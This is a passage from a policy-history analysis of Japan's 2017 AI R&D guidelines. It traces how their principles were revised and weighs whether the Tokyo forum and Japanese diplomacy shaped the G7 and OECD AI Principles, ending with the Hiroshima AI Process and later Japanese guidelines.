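| Safety moved ahead of security | Between December 2016 and June 2017 | Neither |
| Note that transparency doesn't require disclosure of algorithms, source code or training data | Between December 2016 and June 2017 | Neither; members and staff had discussed the limits of transparency |
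| AI defined | Between December 2016 and June 2017 | Written comments |
| "Ensure" replaced by "pay attention to" for transparency, controllability and security | Between December 2016 and June 2017 | Written comments, but only in general terms |
| Future general AI brought within the definition | Between December 2016 and June 2017 | Partly both |

The principle of collaboration came from inside the Conference. Besides Hirano, Shuya Hayashi, a law professor at Nagoya University, wanted AI systems to work together smoothly and asked for common data formats. MIC's staff then considered whether to list the new principle first or seventh. They saw one drawback to listing it first, which was that connecting systems is not a problem specific to AI. But they favoured first place because people often quote only the first few items of a list, and would then mention a principle about benefits as well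 as ones about risks. The Conference kept it there.

No document gives a reason for the new order of safety and security, though Bray may have influenced it, since he had called safety the top priority. The switch probably mattered little in practice, because the July draft contains no rule that ranks the principles. The Conference also extended the safety principle to cover property as well as people's lives and bodies, but limited it to harm that a system does through physical machinery.

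The note on disclosure settled a 2016 debate among members about transparency by rejecting Koichi Takahashi's position on source code. Takahashi, a researcher at RIKEN, had listed source code among the things that should be transparent whatever the AI's design, along with logs of its actions, communications and decisions. Another member, Maruyama, feared that a high standard would hold back development, and proposed "reasonable transparency" because people can't readily inspect how deep learning systems reach decisions. The staff added that transparency had to be balanced against privacy and trade secrets. Under the note, outsiders could still hope to check a system's inputs and outputs, but they would depend heavily on the developer to explain what happened in between.

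The softer verbs probably did more to weaken the text. In the original principles, developers were to "ensure" that people could verify and control AI systems, and to "fulfil" their accountability. In the July draft, they "pay attention to" transparency and control and "endeavour" to be accountable. The Conference said that, in light of the comments and other input, it had clarified that the guidelines were not mandatory and had taken care not to hinder particular techniques, such as deep learning, or particular methods of software development. It didn't attribute the new verbs to any one comment, but they fit this explanation well.

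### Europe and the utilization principles

MIC presented the ten draft utilization principles and the development guidelines to the European Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology on 5 December 2018, at the 24th round of a regular Japan-EU dialogue on information technology policy. MIC drew particular attention to the points still under debate in the utilization principles, and both sides expected the Europeans to send comments.

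By then, however, the Commission was preparing its own ethics guidelines, and its officials described them at the same meeting. The two sides were comparing their own projects, unlike at the 2017 forum.

It is unclear whether the Commission ever sent its comments. The Conference did receive comments on its draft 2019 report, which contained the fuller utilization guidelines. MIC's *報告書2019（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方* (2019) lists the main ones without naming the commenters. One commenter asked the report to use the proper name of the Commission's high-level expert group on AI, because the Commission had several such groups. The commenter plainly knew how the Commission worked, but that is hardly evidence that the Commission wrote the comment.

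Several of the other comments were also minor. One consisted largely of 42 editorial corrections, and another was a question about whether the "final user" in examples such as a self-driving taxi was a business or a consumer. The Conference accepted both. A request to describe the principles as non-binding was more substantial because it concerned the basis of the whole approach. The Conference replied that its basic philosophy already included this, and pointed to a footnote against applying the text word for word as if it were legislation.

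## Did the forums help Japan shape international AI principles?

The OECD confirms that Japan helped get it and the G7 working on AI. There is much less evidence that the 2017 forum, or the draft Hirano presented there, changed the wording of the principles other countries eventually adopted.

How successful the forums were depends partly on what Japan was trying to do. Takaichi (2017) announced the 2017 forum in her New Year message, *平成29年総務大臣年頭所感*, and promised that Japan would play a central role in making the international discussion more concrete and speeding it up. Japan could keep that promise even if nobody adopted any of its draft. But the Conference also wanted other countries to share its guidelines, which is much harder to achieve.

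### The G7 mentions the Japanese draft

G7 ministers met in Turin on 25 and 26 September 2017, two months after the Conference published the development guidelines. In an annex to their declaration, the G7 (2017) noted that national and international events had followed "the debate initiated by" the Takamatsu meeting. The only example they gave was "A.I. R&D Guidelines", "organized by" MIC's advisory experts. Since "organized" describes an event better than a document, the drafters seem to have conflated the guidelines with the events at which people discussed them. If so, this is the closest the G7 came to mentioning the 2017 forum.

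The ministers acknowledged that people were discussing accountability, transparency, privacy, cybersecurity and safety, along with jobs and productivity, but they didn't endorse the nine principles or promise to consider them. They looked forward to more dialogue with the OECD's support, which suited MIC well because it had wanted the OECD involved from the beginning.

In March 2018 the G7's innovation ministers issued a statement on AI at a meeting in Montreal (G7, 2018). They repeated the passage about Takamatsu and the Japanese guidelines almost word for word, so the second citation adds little to the first. The statement was about economic growth, trust and inclusion. The ministers supported respect for privacy, mechanisms for accountability and guidance on human intervention in AI decisions, and they wanted industry to lead much of this work. They also opposed general requirements for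 companies to hand over the source code of mass-market software in order to sell it in a country. The Conference had also declined to ask developers for source code, but the ministers were concerned with trade and did not refer to its position.

When the G7's leaders adopted their own vision for AI at Charlevoix that June, they cited the Montreal statement and the Turin vision ("The World and Japan" Database, 2018). By then the Japanese draft was at most an indirect source, through those two documents.

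Japan had a more active part in the G7's conference on AI in Montreal on 6 December 2018. Each country helped lead one of four themes and prepared a discussion paper on it. Japan and Canada led the accountability theme, with Hori and two Ottawa academics, Ian Kerr and Jason Millar, as chairs. According to MIC's note on the meeting, participants wanted social systems that would turn accountability into trust. They also thought people could trust AI too much as well as too little, and that accountability should cover both how a system works and its results. However, the experts drafting the OECD's principles had already met twice by then, and MIC's note doesn't connect the session with their work.

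### From Paris to the OECD AI Principles

The Conference had a better opportunity in Paris than in Tokyo because the draft was now complete. MIC and the OECD held the Paris event in October 2017, and about 300 people attended, according to a Cabinet Office survey of May 2018. Masahiko Tominaga, a MIC vice-minister, gave an opening address, Sudoh described the Conference, and Hirano presented the development guidelines. In the abstract of its summary of the event, the OECD reported broad agreement that AI needed national and international policy frameworks involving everyone with a stake. The main concerns were transparency, oversight, discrimination and privacy. The abstract does not single out any country's draft.

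Less than four weeks later, the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy discussed what to do next. Its staff proposed an analytical report, followed by work on a formal recommendation from 2019. Twelve delegations, including Japan's, spoke in favour. Britain and Canada suggested limiting the subject to transparency, trustworthiness and ethics, while the Netherlands also wanted to cover access to data.

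Japan's delegates presented the development guidelines but said they were not the Japanese government's unified view. They also insisted that a recommendation must not be regulatory or binding in a way that would discourage AI development. OECD recommendations have no legal force, so this demand was likely to be met.

MIC was asking other countries to share a text that its own government had not adopted. In May 2018 the Cabinet Office convened a council to write separate "human-centric" AI principles, partly for use in the G7 and OECD talks. Sudoh also chaired this council, and Hirano and Hori were members. But according to a MIC staff paper of 31 May 2018, the council treated the development guidelines as only one of three domestic references, the others being from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and the business federation Keidanren.

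That same month, the OECD committee agreed to form an expert group and prepare the recommendation, with eighteen delegations in support. Japan told the committee about the planned Cabinet Office principles and both of the Conference's projects.

The experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and OECD ministers adopted the OECD AI Principles on 22 May 2019, about a year after the committee's decision. The cryptography guidelines, whose timetable MIC's staff had studied in 2016, took slightly longer. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has five principles for everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI, and five recommendations for governments.

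Japan was hosting the G20 that year. At the signing ceremony, a MIC vice-minister said Japan wanted to deepen the G20's discussions based on the OECD text (Permanent Delegation of Japan to the OECD, *OECD recommendation on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, 2019). In June, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed AI principles drawn from that text. This was probably Japan's clearest diplomatic success, since the G20 includes China, India and Russia, and a host has considerable control over the agenda. But Japan was now promoting the OECD's principles instead of the Conference's.

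### Japan's seats in the drafting group

Sudoh, who chaired the Conference, and Hirano, who had led the work on its nine principles, both belonged to the OECD's expert group, so they could argue for their ideas while the international text was being drafted. An official from MIC's research institute also contributed. Their participation is the best evidence that Japan had a chance to influence the wording.

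Many others had the same opportunity. The OECD lists 55 participants, including two European Commission officials, a managing director from IEEE, trade unionists, privacy campaigners and staff of Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI. Four participants, none of them Japanese, moderated the two subgroups, which dealt with the definition of AI and the life cycle of AI systems. The list doesn't record who proposed what.

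South Korea had three members, including Won-ki Min, who chaired both the group and the committee above it. At an OECD event in 2021, a Korean vice-minister cited these two positions as evidence that Korea had "played an important role" in developing the principles (OECD, 2022). On formal positions alone, Korea has a stronger claim than Japan to have shaped them.

A few people connect the drafting group with the 2017 forum. Min was on the forum's programme. Cyrus Hodes, who spoke there, joined the group as an adviser to the United Arab Emirates' AI minister. The OECD also thanked a "Doug Franz". This is probably Douglas Frantz, its former deputy secretary-general, who had sent the forum a video. But all three already worked on AI policy or for the OECD, and could easily have been involved without the forum.

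### Comparing the principles

The more unusual ideas in the Japanese draft mostly left no trace in the OECD's principles, which suggests that the OECD's experts did not rely heavily on the draft.

| Development guidelines, 2017 | Nearest equivalent in the OECD AI Principles, 2019 | Carried over? |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Interoperability, in the advice to governments | Not as a duty on developers |
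| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Yes, with additions |
| Controllability | "Capacity for human determination", as an example of a safeguard | Weakly |
| Safety | Robustness, security and safety | Yes |
| Security | Robustness, security and safety | Yes |
| Privacy | One of several values to respect, and a risk to manage | Yes, but not as a separate principle |
| Ethics | Dignity, autonomy and non-discrimination, in a longer list of values | Yes |
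| User assistance | Information for people affected by AI | Only in part |
| Accountability | Accountability | Yes, in firmer terms |

The OECD did not include anything like collaboration, the first of the nine principles, among the duties of AI developers and users. User assistance, which emphasized giving people suitable choices, also disappeared as a principle. Most of the ideas that survived were ones many other groups shared.

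The OECD also went further than the Conference. Under its principles, people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge the outcome. Developers and operators "should be accountable" for the proper functioning of their systems, whereas under the development guidelines developers only "make efforts" to fulfil their accountability. The OECD expected developers and operators to manage risks at each phase of a system's life, as Carblanc had asked in Tokyo. Its principles also cover inclusive growth, the environment, democratic values, the rule of law and labour rights, none of which is among the Conference's nine principles.

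The Conference's later work comes somewhat closer. Its ten draft utilization principles covered proper use, proper learning, collaboration, safety, security, privacy, dignity and autonomy, fairness, transparency, and accountability. They were meant for people who use AI as well as those who supply it, and gave fairness its own principle. The Conference published them in July 2018, two months before the OECD's experts first met, so the experts could have drawn on them. But they too lacked much of what was new in the OECD's text. MIC held no forum on them, and officials instead presented them in talks with the OECD committee and the European Commission.

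Both the Japanese and the OECD texts consist of general, non-binding principles. This similarity is poor evidence of Japanese influence, because MIC's staff had copied the format from older OECD guidelines.

In 2024 the OECD added to its AI principles that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This addition is close to the Conference's earlier controllability principle. In the revised text, the OECD attributes the changes to developments in technology and policy, including generative AI, and does not credit Japan.

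Japanese officials and advisers have tended to present the two sets of principles as connected. Jitsuzumi did so at the 2021 forum, on a slide headed "Japanese discussions that the world is watching" (in Japanese). His slides set four Japanese texts, including both of the Conference's, beside the OECD recommendation. Jitsuzumi had been a vice-chair of the OECD committee and was well placed to know what happened there, but the slide shows only that the texts cover similar subjects. It does not trace any OECD clause to a Japanese one. One of the four texts, the Cabinet Office's principles, dates from 2019, when the OECD's drafting was nearly over.

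An OECD database entry, *AI R&D Guidelines*, links the Japanese draft to all five OECD principles and to four of the five recommendations for governments. This is weak evidence of a closer connection, because the classification was made afterwards and uses very broad headings. For example, it links the draft to inclusive growth, which is not among the draft's nine principles.

### Others were writing similar principles

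Even the principles that did carry over have several possible sources. The Cabinet Office's survey of May 2018 summarised some of the main ones:

- **Partnership on AI (September 2016):** privacy, security, robustness, human rights and explainability.
- **Asilomar AI Principles (early 2017):** safety, transparency, responsibility, privacy and human control, among 23 principles.
- **IEEE (first version December 2016, second December 2017):** human rights, well-being, accountability, transparency and awareness of misuse.
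- **The European Commission's ethics advisers (March 2018):** dignity, autonomy, justice, democracy, the rule of law, accountability, safety, privacy and sustainability.

The European list explains some parts of the OECD text much better than the Japanese draft does. It includes democracy, the rule of law and sustainability, as well as dignity, which the Conference also had. IEEE's list includes well-being, another term in the OECD's first principle. Both IEEE and the Commission had people in the drafting group.

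Takaichi presented her eight principles in April 2016, before any of these four texts existed, so it is implausible that Japan was merely following them. However, others could have concluded that AI should be safe or respect privacy without Japan's influence. By the end of 2020, researchers working for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that grew out of the G7, had collected 214 sets of AI principles, according to Jitsuzumi's slides. With so many texts covering the same ground, similarity alone can't show who influenced whom.

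### The forum or the diplomacy?

The strongest evidence of Japanese influence concerns the OECD's decision to take up AI, and most of it predates the forums. The OECD devoted its 2016 Technology Foresight Forum to AI, a subject member countries chose "with strong support from" MIC, according to the OECD's *Technology Foresight Forum 2016* (2016).

Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, gave a similar account in a 2024 interview with the Japanese magazine Japan SPOTLIGHT. He said the organisation's AI work began in 2016 "with a good push from Japan", and that this allowed it to start developing the recommendation. He may have been being polite to a Japanese publication, but the OECD's 2016 announcement supports his account.

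Yoichi Iida, a former MIC official who chaired the OECD's digital policy committee, made a stronger claim in June 2025. He said Japan's 2016 proposal to the G7 and OECD had "led to" the OECD AI Principles, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025). Neither he nor Sheehan credited the 2017 forum.

The OECD's own history of the recommendation also suggests this. It lists the 2016 Foresight Forum, which MIC supported, and the 2017 Paris conference, which MIC co-hosted, as early steps. It doesn't mention the Tokyo forum or the Japanese draft.

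MIC had other ways to reach the OECD. Hiroyuki Morikawa, who held a post in the Conference, was a vice-chair of the OECD committee in 2017, and Jitsuzumi was due to follow him. MIC had also seconded an official, Yuki Yokomori, to the OECD. He and an OECD colleague proposed a session for the UN's Internet Governance Forum that December (Porciuncula and Yokomori 2017, *IGF 2017 WS #93 AI*). According to Digital Watch's report, Tominaga presented the Conference's principles at the session, alongside Carblanc and speakers from Microsoft and IEEE, and Min moderated.

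The forum may have helped these efforts by introducing Carblanc and others to the draft. But it didn't prompt the Paris conference, which MIC was already planning in January 2017. It is more plausible that the forum helped Japan get its mention in Turin, although there is no source for this. Italy hosted that meeting, an Italian minister's adviser had spoken in Tokyo six months earlier, and the G7 described the Japanese guidelines as if they were an event.

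The OECD would probably have adopted much the same principles at about the same time without the forum. It might have started work on them later without Japan's push in 2016, but it is hard to say how much later, because European governments and Canada were also becoming interested.

### After 2019

Japan came closer to its original ambition in 2023, when it chaired the G7 and started the Hiroshima AI Process in response to generative AI. That October, G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025*. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* reports that digital ministers endorsed the wider framework on 1 December. The G7 now had a non-binding text for AI developers that Japan had initiated, roughly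 what Takaichi had proposed in 2016.

Unlike the development guidelines, the code also has a reporting system. The OECD published the first 20 company reports in April 2025. By May 2026 there were 25 reporting organisations, and 66 countries and regions had joined a supporting "Friends Group", according to *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), a page by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy. None of these sources traces the Hiroshima process to the Conference's forums. Sheehan said that the OECD AI Principles had helped advance the process.

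In April 2024, MIC and Japan's industry ministry incorporated the Conference's two sets of guidelines into their *AI Guidelines for Business*. By this time the OECD was also influencing Japan. The OECD (2024) reported that the Japanese government had referred to the OECD AI Principles in major initiatives, including discussions at its AI Strategy Council. Iida said that Japan's AI law, enacted in May 2025, also reflected the principles.

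The Conference still existed in March 2025, with Sudoh as chair and Hirano as vice-chair, according to MIC's membership list. Takaichi became prime minister that October.
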